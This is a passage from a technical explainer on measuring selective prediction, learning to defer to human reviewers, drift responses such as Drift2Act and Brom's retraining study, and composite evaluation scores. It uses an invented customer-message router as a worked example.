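| Accuracy of model and reviewers together | (10,000 − 240 − 100) / 10,000 | 96.6% |
| Cost per case | (340 × 10 + 2,000 × 1) / 10,000 | 0.54 |

The router and the employees do better together than either would alone. Without reviewers, accuracy would be 90.6% and the cost per message 0.94. If employees reviewed every message and got 95% right, the cost per message would be 1.50.

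Some of these measures are easy to improve in useless ways. Escalating every message catches all of the router's errors, and escalating only a few messages that the router is almost certain to get wrong makes nearly every escalation necessary. Cost per case is harder to game, but it depends on two prices the company must estimate.

An escalation counts as needed if the router's own answer would have been wrong, so the company has to record that answer even when an employee decides. The company can also use the record to find reviews in which an employee replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If employees correct 640 of the router's 700 errors but misroute 40 messages that the router had right, the net gain is 600 correctly routed messages.

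### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow described the best trade-off between errors and rejected cases. If reviewers never make mistakes, the rule for a single case follows from two costs. Let p be the chance that the router is wrong about a message. Letting the router decide costs 10p on average, and a review costs 1. The company should therefore escalate when 10p > 1, which means when the chance of error exceeds one in ten. In general:

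escalate if p > cost of a review / cost of an error

The company's confidence threshold of 0.9 is right for these costs. If a misrouted message cost 50 units, the threshold would be 0.98. The rule has no quota, so the number of escalations each month depends on how many messages the router scores below the threshold.

The rule requires calibrated confidence values. If predictions with a stated confidence of 0.95 are wrong 15% of the time, the router will keep messages that it should pass on. This can happen even when the model has a good AURC.

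### When the reviewer also errs

If the reviewer has a chance q of being wrong, escalating a message costs 1 + 10q instead of 1. The company should escalate when 10p > 1 + 10q, or

p − q > 0.1

If reviewers err on 5% of messages, referral is justified only when the router's chance of error exceeds 15%, so the confidence threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.85.

The reviewer's chance of error also varies from message to message. For the complaint about both a late parcel and a double charge, the router might have a 40% chance of choosing the wrong team and the reviewer a 35% chance. A review would then save 0.5 units on average and cost 1. For a plain question about the new thermostat, the chances might be 20% and 1%, so a review would save 1.9 units on average. Only the thermostat question is worth escalating, even though the router is more confident about it than about the complaint.

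Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate whether the model or a human reviewer is more likely to be right about each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) gives the ideal rule for assigning cases when reviews are free and all errors are equally serious. If the model is more likely to be right than every reviewer, it decides the case. Otherwise, the case goes to the reviewer most likely to be right.

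### Drift2Act and its seven actions

Chow's rule takes the model as given, but after a drift the company can also change the model. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, treat escalation as one of several possible responses, each with a cost. Their system, Drift2Act, chooses among seven actions at each step of a data stream:

| Action | Cost | Gain if inputs drift | Gain if labels drift | Gain if one subgroup drifts |
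|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recalibrate confidence | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Adapt to recent unlabelled inputs | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Request labels | 0.05 each | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Retrain | 12.0 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Restore an earlier model | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Hand off cases, for example to people | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

A gain of 1 means that the error rate 150 steps later is 10 percentage points lower than if the system had done nothing. Lamaakal and colleagues estimated the gains by creating artificial drifts and trying each action on them.

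During operation, Drift2Act estimates the probability of each kind of drift from monitoring signals such as MMD and changes in average uncertainty. It then weights the gains by these probabilities. If input drift has a probability of 70% and label drift 30%, the expected gain from adapting is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.58, and the expected gain from requesting labels is 0.40. Drift2Act subtracts a multiple of the action's cost from each expected gain, and also subtracts a penalty if the error rate would probably stay too high.

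Drift2Act has this free choice only while it can show that the recent error rate is at most 20%. Otherwise, it must hand off cases immediately, then restore an earlier model or retrain as soon as the waiting times between such changes allow (400 steps for restoring and 800 for retraining).

### A bound from delayed labels

In the experiments, a label arrives 50 steps after its case. To estimate the recent error rate, Drift2Act takes a window of 1,024 cases old enough to have labels, picks some at random and requests their labels. It adds a safety margin to the error rate in this sample:

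bound = error rate in the sample + √( ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of labels and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. Drift2Act divides a total δ of 5% among all time steps, giving later steps ever smaller shares. The probability is then at least 95% that the window's true error rate stays within the bound at every step. This holds even if the system decides how many labels to request based on what it has already seen.

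The guarantee requires a random sample from the whole window, so it fails if the labels come mostly from suspicious cases. It also covers the average error rate over the window, not the rate on cases arriving now. Suppose a drift raises the error rate from 5% to 50% overnight. The window's average passes the 20% limit only when about 341 of its 1,024 cases are new, which takes roughly 390 steps, including the label delay. The margin makes the bound cross the limit sooner, but the guarantee alone does not rule out this delay. After retraining, the window can also contain cases the model has just trained on, and a low error rate on those may not carry over to new ones.

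With 64 labels, the margin is 0.30 for a single check at δ = 5%, and it rises to 0.45 by step 1,000 because later checks get smaller shares of δ. The published settings request at most 64 labels at a time, so even an error-free sample would exceed the 20% limit, and Drift2Act would have to hand off cases constantly. To pass at step 1,000, it would need about 370 error-free labels. Constant handoff doesn't fit the reported results, in which Drift2Act took unnecessary actions in only 9% to 13% of steps. The experiments probably combined labels from several requests or used a narrower margin.

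### What the experiments found

Lamaakal and colleagues tested Drift2Act on three streams. The first, Camelyon17, contains tissue images from several hospitals, moving from one hospital to the next and later returning to an earlier one. The second, DomainNet, contains images of objects in different styles, such as sketches, paintings and photographs. The third contains small photographs from CIFAR with artificial drifts in the inputs, the labels or one subgroup.

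All the systems had the same monitoring signals. One only raised alarms, one adapted at every step, and one retrained every 1,200 steps. Another handed off each case with a confidence below 0.6 but never changed the model. The last was Drift2Act without its bound. Each cell gives the total cost, the number of safety violations and the recovery time in steps:

| System | Camelyon17 | DomainNet | CIFAR with artificial drift |
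|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 3.2 / 46 / 210 | 4.1 / 63 / 260 | 2.6 / 52 / 185 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 / 3 / 74 | 64.0 / 6 / 110 | 52.0 / 4 / 66 |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 / 9 / 96 | 45.0 / 14 / 132 | 36.0 / 10 / 92 |
| Handoff by confidence | 9.8 / 14 / 160 | 12.4 / 27 / 205 | 8.6 / 19 / 148 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 18.7 / 7 / 98 | 22.5 / 11 / 141 | 16.8 / 8 / 84 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 / 0 / 62 | 29.8 / 1 / 88 | 21.2 / 0 / 58 |

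Drift2Act had the fewest violations and the fastest recovery on all three streams, at less than half the cost of constant adaptation. On Camelyon17, adding the bound raised the cost by about a third and reduced violations from seven to zero. In a separate comparison on the same stream, Drift2Act had four violations when a single drift score replaced the probabilities of different kinds of drift, and two when it requested labels at a fixed rate.

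In the Drift2Act experiments, a safety violation is a time step on which the error rate exceeds 20%, rather than a single harmful decision. A system that is wrong 19% of the time at every step has no violations. When the system can hand off cases to reviewers, the error rate is the selective risk, which excludes those cases. Handing off more cases can therefore prevent violations even if the reviewers get every one of them wrong. Lamaakal and colleagues include a minimum coverage in their definitions, but they don't report how many cases Drift2Act handed off, and they don't model the reviewers' errors. Three of the five escalation measures are therefore missing, along with the combined accuracy of the model and reviewers.

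The reported cost also differs from the company's cost per case. It includes the system's actions but not its wrong answers, so the system that only raises alarms has the lowest reported cost. Handing off cases adds 0.3 per step, whether the reviewers receive one case or fifty.

The numbers also conflict with the printed definitions. Recovery time is the number of steps from the start of a drift until the error rate is back at 20% or below. A recovery time of 62 steps should therefore mean at least 62 violations, but Drift2Act has none on Camelyon17. Every row of the table has the same problem. The costs are also inconsistent. Adapting costs 1 unit per step, so 58 units would cover only 58 steps, but one system needed 210 to recover. Lamaakal and colleagues may have counted violations and costs over longer blocks of data. The ranking may still be right, but "zero violations" is not evidence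 that the error rate never exceeded 20%.

The comparison with handoff by confidence is also weak because it uses a threshold of 0.6. By Chow's rule, that threshold suits a company for which an error costs only 2.5 times as much as a review. A higher threshold might have prevented more violations at little extra cost.

### Pap smears and perfect reviewers

*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* shows more clearly what researchers can report without modelling a reviewer. It uses 917 images of single cells, 675 of them abnormal, to compare one image classifier with an ensemble that averages the probabilities of two classifiers. The two systems' accuracies did not differ significantly, but the ensemble was much better at assigning low confidence to its errors.

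The main practical result is the share of images that each system could decide before its first error, which was 18.3% for the single model and 72.8% for the ensemble. The other images would go to a cytologist, a specialist who examines cells. The lower rows of this table follow from the published figures, and the last one adds an invented error rate for the cytologist:

| | Single model | Ensemble |
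|---|---|---|
| Errors if the system decides every image | 31 | 25 |
| Abnormal images missed | 10 | 14 |
| Normal images flagged as abnormal | 21 | 11 |
| Images decided before the first error | 168 | 668 |
| Images referred | 749 | 249 |
| Share of referrals that were needed | 4% | 10% |
| Errors if the cytologist gets 5% of referrals wrong | 37 | 12 |

With a perfect cytologist, both systems make no errors and differ only in workload. With a cytologist who errs on 5% of referred images, the ensemble's errors fall from 25 to about 12, but the single model's errors rise from 31 to about 37. Referral reduces errors only if the cytologist errs on fewer than 10% of the images referred by the ensemble, or fewer than 4% of those referred by the single model. The referred images may also be harder than average for a person.

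Where the first error occurs depends on a single image and can be known only after labelling the whole test set, but a clinic would have to choose its threshold in advance. According to the study, 72.8% should not be treated as a clinically validated setting. Abnormal cells are also far more common in this collection than in a screening programme.

A false alarm leads to another examination, while a missed abnormality can leave a patient untreated. If both systems decided every image, the single model would be the better choice if a missed abnormality were considered more than 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. The ensemble's AURC is half the single model's, but AURC weights both errors equally.

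### Reviewers with error rates and limited time

Modelling reviewers requires data on how individual people decide, and such data are scarce. When they wrote *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) knew of only two suitable public datasets with real people. One has 22 experts' readings of 4,374 chest X-rays, and the other has 170 crowd workers' ratings of 1,471 tweets, with about 87 tweets per worker.

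They therefore simulated 50 fraud analysts who review bank account applications. Each analyst's chance of error depends on the details of the application and on the score from a fraud model. An analyst can handle only a limited number of applications per batch. The per-batch limit matters because a team that can review 2,000 messages a month may be unable to review 500 on the day of a product recall.

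In the simplest method, the system declines the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, assigns the next highest to random analysts until they have no time left, and accepts the rest. Another method predicts each analyst's errors and finds the cheapest assignment for the whole batch. The loss counts a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongly declined customer as about 0.05. The model alone had a loss of 918. With batches of 250 applications and all analysts present, the results were:

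| Analysts | Random, up to 20% reviewed | Random, up to 50% | Matched, up to 20% | Matched, up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed team | 755 | 759 | 789 | 765 |
| Standard | 742 | 739 | 788 | 782 |
| Strongly influenced by the model's score | 813 | 815 | 810 | 783 |
| Reliant on few details | 766 | 752 | 755 | 737 |
| Biased against older customers | 736 | 722 | 714 | 687 |

Every team reduced the loss, but the reduction ranged from 11% to 25% depending on who reviewed and how the system assigned cases. Analysts who mostly followed the model's score helped least, since they tended to repeat its mistakes. With random assignment, raising the limit from 20% to 50% made little difference. The loss leaves out the analysts' time, so the lower limit would look better if that time were included in a cost per case.

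Predicting individual errors helped with analysts who decided in simple ways, but with the standard analysts it did worse than random assignment. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to learn from. The team with analysts biased against older customers had the lowest loss, 687, so a company that looked only at total loss would choose it. But its rate of wrongly declined applications was more than four times as high in one age group as in the other, compared with three times for the model alone.

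The 2024 study by Alves and colleagues assigns fraud alerts to nine simulated analysts and a model under similar limits. Its method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one scenario, the analysts misjudged 27% of alerts, but most of these errors were false alarms, each costing 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud. The analysts' average cost per alert was therefore about 0.033, compared with 0.051 for declining every flagged application. The simulation guarantees some such advantage because it includes only analysts who do better than automatic rejection.

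Workload limits also affect how developers should train the model. Some methods for learning to defer train the model to specialise in the cases it will decide itself, without penalising its mistakes on those it will refer to reviewers. Alves and colleagues object that such a model will do badly when reviewers are absent and it has to decide the cases meant for them.

Reviewers also change over time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a reviewer's accuracy depend on how much work they have already done. If the company's employees err on 2% of messages in the morning and 12% in the evening, the router should escalate a message only when its own chance of error exceeds 12% in the morning or 22% in the evening. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests systems with reviewers who come and go and whose accuracy drifts between perfect and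 random. But according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most recent methods that include workload limits learn from data collected in advance.

Waiting time also matters when deciding whether to escalate a case. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), escalated cases join a queue, so the drawback of escalating another depends on how many are already waiting. A message that is worth escalating on a quiet morning may not be worth escalating during a product recall, when the queue is so long that the review would come too late to help the customer.

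### Labels from escalated cases only

Ordinary review produces labels only for escalated cases. The router was wrong on 35% of the 2,000 messages that the company's employees reviewed, but on only 3% of the accepted messages and 9.4% of all messages. The company can't calculate the overall error rate or the share of errors that it escalates, because it doesn't know about the 240 errors that no employee saw.

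These labels can also miss a sudden deterioration. Suppose that, after the refund decision, the router confidently sends 400 disputes to the wrong team. The error rate among accepted messages rises from 3% to 8%, but the reviewed messages look the same as before. In the setting of *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, labels also arrive only after reviewers reach a case in the queue, so a surge in escalations delays evidence about its cause.

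The remedy is to review a random sample of accepted messages as well. An audit of 200 would find about six errors in a normal month and about 16 after the change in refunds. It costs 200 units, or 0.02 per message. Each audited message represents 40 accepted ones, so six errors imply 240 in total. Combining the two groups in their true proportions gives the overall error rate:

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 35% = 9.4%

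The same weights can keep difficult messages from dominating the next round of training. The estimate is still rough, since six errors in 200 are consistent with a true rate of about 1.4% to 6.4%.

An audit has to be random to be useful in this way. Where full random sampling is impractical, Lamaakal and colleagues suggest reserving a small share of label requests for random sampling and using the rest to investigate suspicious cases.

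Reviewers' mistakes also affect audits. If employees err on 5% of messages, they will disagree with the router on about 16 of the 200 even in a normal month, and the router will be wrong in only six of those cases. This looks the same as the deterioration after the refund change. A second employee can settle the 16 disagreements with little extra work, but will miss messages on which the router and the first employee made the same mistake. These shared mistakes are more likely if employees can see the router's answer, so the company should hide it during an audit.

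## Measuring several parts on one stream: a preregistered test of retraining under drift

The invented company can use its audit of accepted messages to decide when to retrain the router and when to change its threshold. In the single-author preprint *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) compared both responses by measuring retraining, accuracy and review costs in the same runs. Brom preregistered the main test by writing down the criterion for success before running it.

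The study examines typed decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of possible answers described in words, and return a probability for each answer. Users can supply a different list each time, whereas an ordinary classifier has its classes built in. The drift experiment uses Laya, an open model with 322 million parameters. It reads short requests to a digital assistant and picks the user's intent, such as checking the weather, from five options. The target is for Laya to be right in at least 95% of accepted cases, which is a selective risk of at most 5%.

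### Why thresholds miss their target

If the threshold is the lowest one at which at least 95% of accepted cases in a labelled sample are right, the true accuracy is about as likely to be below 95% as above it. This obvious rule lowers the threshold until the sample only just meets the target, so the true accuracy tends to be close to 95%. With 500 accepted cases, the sample accuracy typically differs from the true accuracy by about one percentage point.

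Brom tested the rule in 190 evaluations, each with its own combination of model, data and target. In each, Brom drew thousands of labelled samples from a fixed set of cases, chose a threshold with each sample, and checked that threshold on the whole set. The rule failed an evaluation if clearly more than 5% of the thresholds missed the target, which happened in 147 of the 190.

The share of thresholds that missed the target is a different figure, averaging 48% for Laya as released, 32% for fine-tuned versions of Laya, and 29% for Jev, a commercial model. The rule did well where a model was accurate enough to accept nearly everything. It also counted as a success in a fact-checking task where no threshold qualified, because a model that accepts nothing cannot miss the target.

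*Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a safer method. Evaluators start with the highest threshold, count the n accepted cases in the sample and the c right answers among them, and calculate how likely a result this good would be if the true accuracy were exactly 95%:

p = probability of at least c right answers in n cases, each right with probability 0.95

If p is at most 5%, the threshold passes and they try the next lower one. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. With 100 accepted cases, 99 right answers are enough (p = 3.7%) but 98 are not (p = 12%). With 500 accepted cases, up to 16 can be wrong, so the sample accuracy has to be at least 96.8%. With fewer than 59 accepted cases, p is above 5% even if every answer is right, so the method skips the threshold.

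The guarantee depends on testing the thresholds in a fixed order. Suppose 0.80 is the first threshold on the way down at which true accuracy is below 95%. The method can end on a bad threshold only if 0.80 passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this guarantee, like the one for set coverage, holds however bad the model is. But this one concerns the answers on which the system acts.

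Learn then Test met the target in all 190 evaluations, but it let the models decide fewer cases alone than the simpler rule did. Laya as released decided an average of 89 cases per 1,000 instead of 277, and fine-tuned versions decided 652 instead of 737.

The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same source as the sample. When Brom applied thresholds from one part of a dataset to another, a fine-tuned Laya model's overall accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.5%, which was enough to make 30% of the Learn then Test thresholds miss a 99% target. In English, Jev's accuracy among accepted cases was 96.2%, only 1.2 points above a 95% target. With thresholds set on English text, it met that target in 8 of 51 other language versions of the data and missed it in every version where its accuracy fell by 1.2 points or more.

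### Nine policies and four kinds of stream

Drift breaks the guarantee in the same way, so the system has to respond. Brom built three drifts. In the first, requests start to arrive on five topics missing from Laya's initial training. In the second, the language changes from Portuguese to English. In the third, two pairs of intents swap labels, which is a real drift like the company's decision to move refund disputes. A control stream has no drift.

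Each stream has 9,000 cases. The drift begins somewhere between case 3,000 and case 5,000, either abruptly or over 1,000 cases. There were 60 streams for each drift and 30 control streams, and every policy ran on all of them:

| Policy | What it does |
|---|---|
| Frozen model | Keeps the original model and threshold |
| Threshold reset | Repeats Learn then Test after every window of 500 cases, without retraining |
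| Recalibration | Re-estimates accuracy at each level of confidence, without retraining |
| ACI (adaptive conformal inference) | Keeps adjusting the threshold as labels arrive, without retraining |
| Scheduled retraining | Retrains every 3,000 cases |
| DDM, ADWIN, Page-Hinkley | Three policies that retrain when the named detector signals drift |
| Brom's loop | Retrains when accuracy among accepted cases is very probably below 95% |

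All the policies get a label for every escalated case and for a random 5% audit sample of accepted ones. The detectors and the loop's trigger use only the audit labels, which avoids the bias of labels from escalated cases. Retraining fine-tunes the current model on the latest 4,000 labelled cases, with some replay of the initial training data.

The loop then adopts a retrained model only if that model very probably does better on recent labelled cases held out for the comparison. After that, it sets a new threshold with a Bayesian method related to Learn then Test, which accepts more cases but has no guarantee.

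The test uses the invented company's prices: 10 for each wrong decision on an accepted case and 1 for each label, whether from an escalation or the audit. Retraining is free in the main analysis.

Brom compared the loop with scheduled retraining, the best alternative in preliminary tuning. To pass, the loop had to:

- cost less under at least two of the three drifts, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero
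- leave at most two percentage points more windows below the 95% target after the drift
- retrain no more often on the control stream, where every retraining is a false retrain

### The loop fails its test

The average cost per case was:

| Policy | New topics | New language | Swapped labels | No drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brom's loop | 0.764 | 0.402 | 0.825 | 0.433 |
| Scheduled retraining | 0.720 | 0.466 | 0.806 | 0.482 |
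| DDM | 0.843 | 0.448 | 0.838 | 0.500 |
| ADWIN | 0.795 | 0.427 | 0.883 | 0.475 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.815 | 0.428 | 0.843 | 0.476 |
| Recalibration | 0.742 | 0.406 | 0.781 | 0.436 |
| Threshold reset | 0.668 | 0.413 | 0.773 | 0.442 |
| ACI | 0.917 | 0.430 | 0.879 | 0.478 |
| Frozen model | 0.920 | 0.427 | 0.883 | 0.475 |

The other main results were the share of windows after the drift with accuracy below 95%, and the number of retrainings per stream:

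| Policy | Below target, new topics | Below target, new language | Below target, swapped labels | Retrainings, new topics | Retrainings, swapped labels | Retrainings, no drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brom's loop | 86% | 0% | 93% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Scheduled retraining | 83% | 26% | 62% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| DDM | 91% | 8% | 65% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| ADWIN | 88% | 3% | 96% | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
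| Page-Hinkley | 93% | 5% | 77% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Recalibration | 57% | 0% | 38% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Threshold reset | 37% | 0% | 21% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ACI | 94% | 3% | 95% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Frozen model | 94% | 3% | 96% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The loop cost less than scheduled retraining only when the language changed, and that drift was harmless. The frozen model's accuracy on accepted cases rose by 0.1 points with the new language, but fell by 6.0 points with the new topics and 9.5 points with the swapped labels. Under these two harmful drifts, the loop cost 0.044 and 0.020 more per case than scheduled retraining. Under both, it also failed the condition on windows below target and met only the condition on false retrains.

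Ignoring the work of retraining favours the schedule. In a second preregistered analysis, each retraining counted as 50 reviews, and the differences under the harmful drifts were no longer statistically detectable. Based on the published averages, the loop would match the schedule if each retraining counted as about 190 reviews for the new topics and about 100 for the swapped labels. A company that has to test every new model before release could easily put that much work into each retraining.

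The loop had the lowest average cost on the control stream, but avoiding false retrains can't be the whole reason. The frozen model never retrained either, and its average cost was 0.475, compared with the loop's 0.433, so that difference must come from the thresholds. Recalibration and threshold reset had average costs close to the loop's, and Brom detected no difference between them.

### Why retraining did not restore accuracy

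The loop retrained about once per harmful drift and never without drift, which would look excellent on its own. But it typically reacted late, 1,924 cases after the new topics appeared and 2,792 after the labels swapped. The audit covers only about 25 accepted cases per window, so if the error rate among accepted cases doubles from 5% to 10%, the expected number of errors rises from 1.25 to 2.5, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The loop also required 99% confidence that accuracy was below target before it retrained.

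The detectors had the same small supply of labels. DDM retrained 2.0 times per stream without drift and 2.1 or 2.2 times with harmful drift, so its alarms gave little indication of whether anything had changed. ADWIN never retrained on the control stream or after the labels swapped, so its cost in both cases was exactly the same as the frozen model's. The experiment tested only a 5% audit rate, and the detectors might do better with more labels.

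Late alarms don't fully explain the missed targets, because scheduled retraining uses no alarms and still left 83% and 62% of windows below target. For the loop, at least, part of the problem was the threshold it chose after retraining. Brom tested several repairs in a follow-up. Under the new topics, setting the threshold on cases not used in the latest retraining reduced the share of windows below target by 9 points. Under the swapped labels, testing thresholds in the strict order of Learn then Test reduced the share by 22 points but required 124 more labels per 1,000 cases.

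Weighting each audited case by the number of accepted cases it represents, as in the company's audit, also improved results under the swapped labels by 18 points, with a smaller drawback. Combining all three repairs kept the gain for the new topics but not for the swapped labels, possibly because too little usable data remained for any threshold to qualify.

The loop's test for new models also did some harm. Adopting every retrained model would have lowered the cost slightly under both harmful drifts, so the test must have rejected some useful ones.

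### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Threshold reset had the lowest cost and the fewest windows below target under both harmful drifts, but it left the model unchanged and mainly sent more cases to reviewers. It needed 302 labels per 1,000 cases with the new topics, compared with 110 for the loop, and 572 with the swapped labels, compared with 133. Since 5% of accepted cases are audited, 572 labels mean that Laya decided only about 45% of cases alone.

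Threshold reset ties with the frozen model on false retrains because neither ever retrains. The loop uses fewer labels than threshold reset. A ranking by cost combines errors and labels, but it depends on the prices assigned to them.

Subtracting the cost of the labels from the total gives the number of wrong decisions, so other prices can be applied to the same runs. The last row of this table assumes that reviewers also make mistakes:

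| | Loop, new topics | Reset, new topics | Loop, swapped labels | Reset, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels per 1,000 cases | 110 | 302 | 133 | 572 |
| Wrong decisions by the model per 1,000 cases | 65 | 37 | 69 | 20 |
| Cost per case if an error costs 5 reviews | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Cost per case if an error costs 10 reviews | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Same, with reviewers wrong on 5% of escalated cases | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.05 |

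Threshold reset is cheaper than the loop only if an error costs more than about 7 reviews under the new topics, or about 9 under the swapped labels. Brom set the cost of an error at 10 reviews, just above both figures. At 100 reviews, which Brom also tested, threshold reset was the cheapest policy on all four kinds of stream.

Brom's cost assumes perfect reviewers. If they err on 5% of escalated cases, the same rate as the invented company's employees, threshold reset loses its advantage under the new topics and has a clear disadvantage under the swapped labels. The study also sets no limit on how many cases the reviewers can handle. A team with time for 200 cases per 1,000 would build up a backlog if it used threshold reset under either harmful drift.

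The accuracy target can also conflict with the costs assigned to errors and reviews. When an error costs 10 times as much as a review, the model should, by Chow's rule, keep any case with less than a 10% chance of error. But the policies aim for 95% accuracy among accepted cases whatever an error costs, so a policy can meet the target and still escalate more cases than is worthwhile.

### How far the results reach

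Brom preregistered only the comparison between the loop and scheduled retraining. The negative result is fairly convincing because it counts against Brom's own method and the criterion was fixed in advance. The success of threshold reset is weaker evidence, because Brom chose that comparison after seeing the results. In a wider set of 64 exploratory comparisons between policies, 27 showed a gain in efficiency, and 19 of these gains remained after correcting for the number of tests.

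Brom tuned the policies on streams of only 4,000 cases, where the drift came earlier. Threshold reset ranked last on those streams, so it was not the official comparator. Brom did not test whether the shorter streams explain the reversal.

Tuning also limited how well recalibration performed. This policy gives older labels less weight. The fastest discount in the tuning range reduced their weight by 10% per window, but in a later run, Brom reduced it by 20%. With the new topics, the share of windows below target fell from 57% to 26%, better than threshold reset's 37%. With the swapped labels, the share fell from 38% to 22%, and the cost was 0.762, slightly below threshold reset's 0.773. A different tuning range could therefore have changed which policy came first.

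All the main results come from one small model and artificial drifts in one dataset. Brom also ran the policies on news headlines that changed from one year to the next. The loop had the lowest average cost in nine of ten year-to-year changes. But only five of the ten changes lowered the frozen model's accuracy by at least two points, and over those five the difference between the loop and scheduled retraining was not statistically detectable. In the year with the largest drop in accuracy, threshold reset had the lowest cost per case at 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the loop and 1.64 for scheduled retraining.

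Forgetting is the missing measure, because the study doesn't separately report a retrained model's accuracy on the original data. (Brom uses "forgetting" to mean giving old labels less weight.) After the new topics arrive, each window's accuracy covers old and new topics together, so better results on the new topics could hide worse results on the old ones.

The change of language hardly affected the frozen model, which was below target in 3% of windows, but scheduled retraining was below target in 26%. This hints that retraining did damage, which could be due to worse models, badly chosen thresholds or both.

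Scoring every retrained model on held-out Portuguese requests from the original topics would help separate these explanations. For the swapped labels, evaluators would have to relabel or drop the four affected intents, as with the company's old refund messages. They would also have to check the replayed training data, because unless somebody corrected its labels, replay would have kept training Laya on answers that the drift had made wrong.

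## Combining the measures into one score: three composites and what they hide

In Brom's experiment, the best policy depended on whether the ranking used total cost, the number of labels or the share of windows below target. A company that can run only one policy may want a composite score, which is a single number computed from several measures. Evaluators build the score by choosing the measures, converting them to a common scale, weighting each and combining the results.

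The usual combination is a weighted average. With scaled scores q between 0 and 1, and weights w that add up to 1, it is

weighted score = w₁ × q₁ + w₂ × q₂ + … + wₖ × qₖ

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes this formula as transparent but compensatory, which means that a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead:

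geometric score = q₁^w₁ × q₂^w₂ × … × qₖ^wₖ

A single score near zero then pulls the whole composite down.

### Scaling is already a judgement

Backward transfer (BWT) runs from −1 to 1, so evaluators have to convert it to a 0-to-1 scale. They can add 1 and halve the result, which turns BWTs of −0.05 and −0.25 into 0.475 and 0.375, or add 1 and cap the result at 1, which turns them into 0.95 and 0.75. With the same weights, the same difference in forgetting changes the composite twice as much under the second method.

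AURC depends on accuracy. If a classifier errs on 10% of cases and its confidence scores are uninformative, 1 − AURC is still 0.90 out of 1, while 1 − normalised AURC is 0.

The time between false alarms and the mean time ratio have no upper limit, so someone has to decide what value gets a full score. False alarms 40 days apart score 0.40 if a full score is set at 100 days, and 0.80 if it is set at 50.

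Taking the limits from the results themselves causes a different problem. *PaperFlow* (2026), a benchmark for systems that recommend new research papers each day, has a composite for how well they follow a change in the reader's interests. One of its seven parts, worth 10 points out of 100, is

1 − (delay − shortest delay) / (longest delay − shortest delay)

Suppose the shortest and longest delays come from the systems being compared. If one system adapts in two days and another in three, their scores differ by 10 points. Adding a third system that takes 12 days reduces that difference to 1 point.

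Whether a behavior raises or lowers a score can also be a choice. *PaperFlow* gives up to 15 points for no longer recommending papers on the reader's old topics, which a retention test could count as forgetting.

### The 2018 score: memory and computing

Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, proposed a composite because they thought that research on continual learning looked at little except forgetting. It has seven criteria, all between 0 and 1:

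| Criterion | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mean of the accuracy matrix's diagonal and everything below it |
| Remembering | 1 minus the size of BWT if BWT is negative, otherwise 1 |
| Positive BWT | BWT if it is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Forward transfer | Mean of the cells above the diagonal |
| Model size | Size of the first model divided by the current size, averaged over tasks |
| Sample storage | 1 minus stored examples as a share of all training data, averaged over tasks |
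| Computing | Operations for one pass through the data divided by operations used, averaged over tasks |

They tested five strategies on 100 classes of small photographs, taught ten at a time. Naive training has no real protection against forgetting, while cumulative training starts from scratch each time on all the data so far. SI, like EWC, penalises changes to important weights, and LwF trains the model to preserve its earlier outputs. The composite appears with three sets of weights:

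| Strategy | Accuracy | Remembering | Model size | Storage | Computing | Equal weights | 40% accuracy, 10% computing | 40% accuracy, 20% computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.577 | 0.655 | 0.603 |
| Naive | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.514 | 0.553 | 0.531 |
| Cumulative | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.513 | 0.622 | 0.537 |
| EWC | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.489 | 0.645 | 0.582 |
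| SI | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.486 | 0.637 | 0.577 |

With equal weights, naive training ranks second and scores almost the same as cumulative training, although its accuracy is 34 points lower. Its advantage in storage and computing (0.75 in total) offsets its disadvantage in accuracy and backward transfer (0.74). When accuracy has 40% of the weight, naive training comes last.

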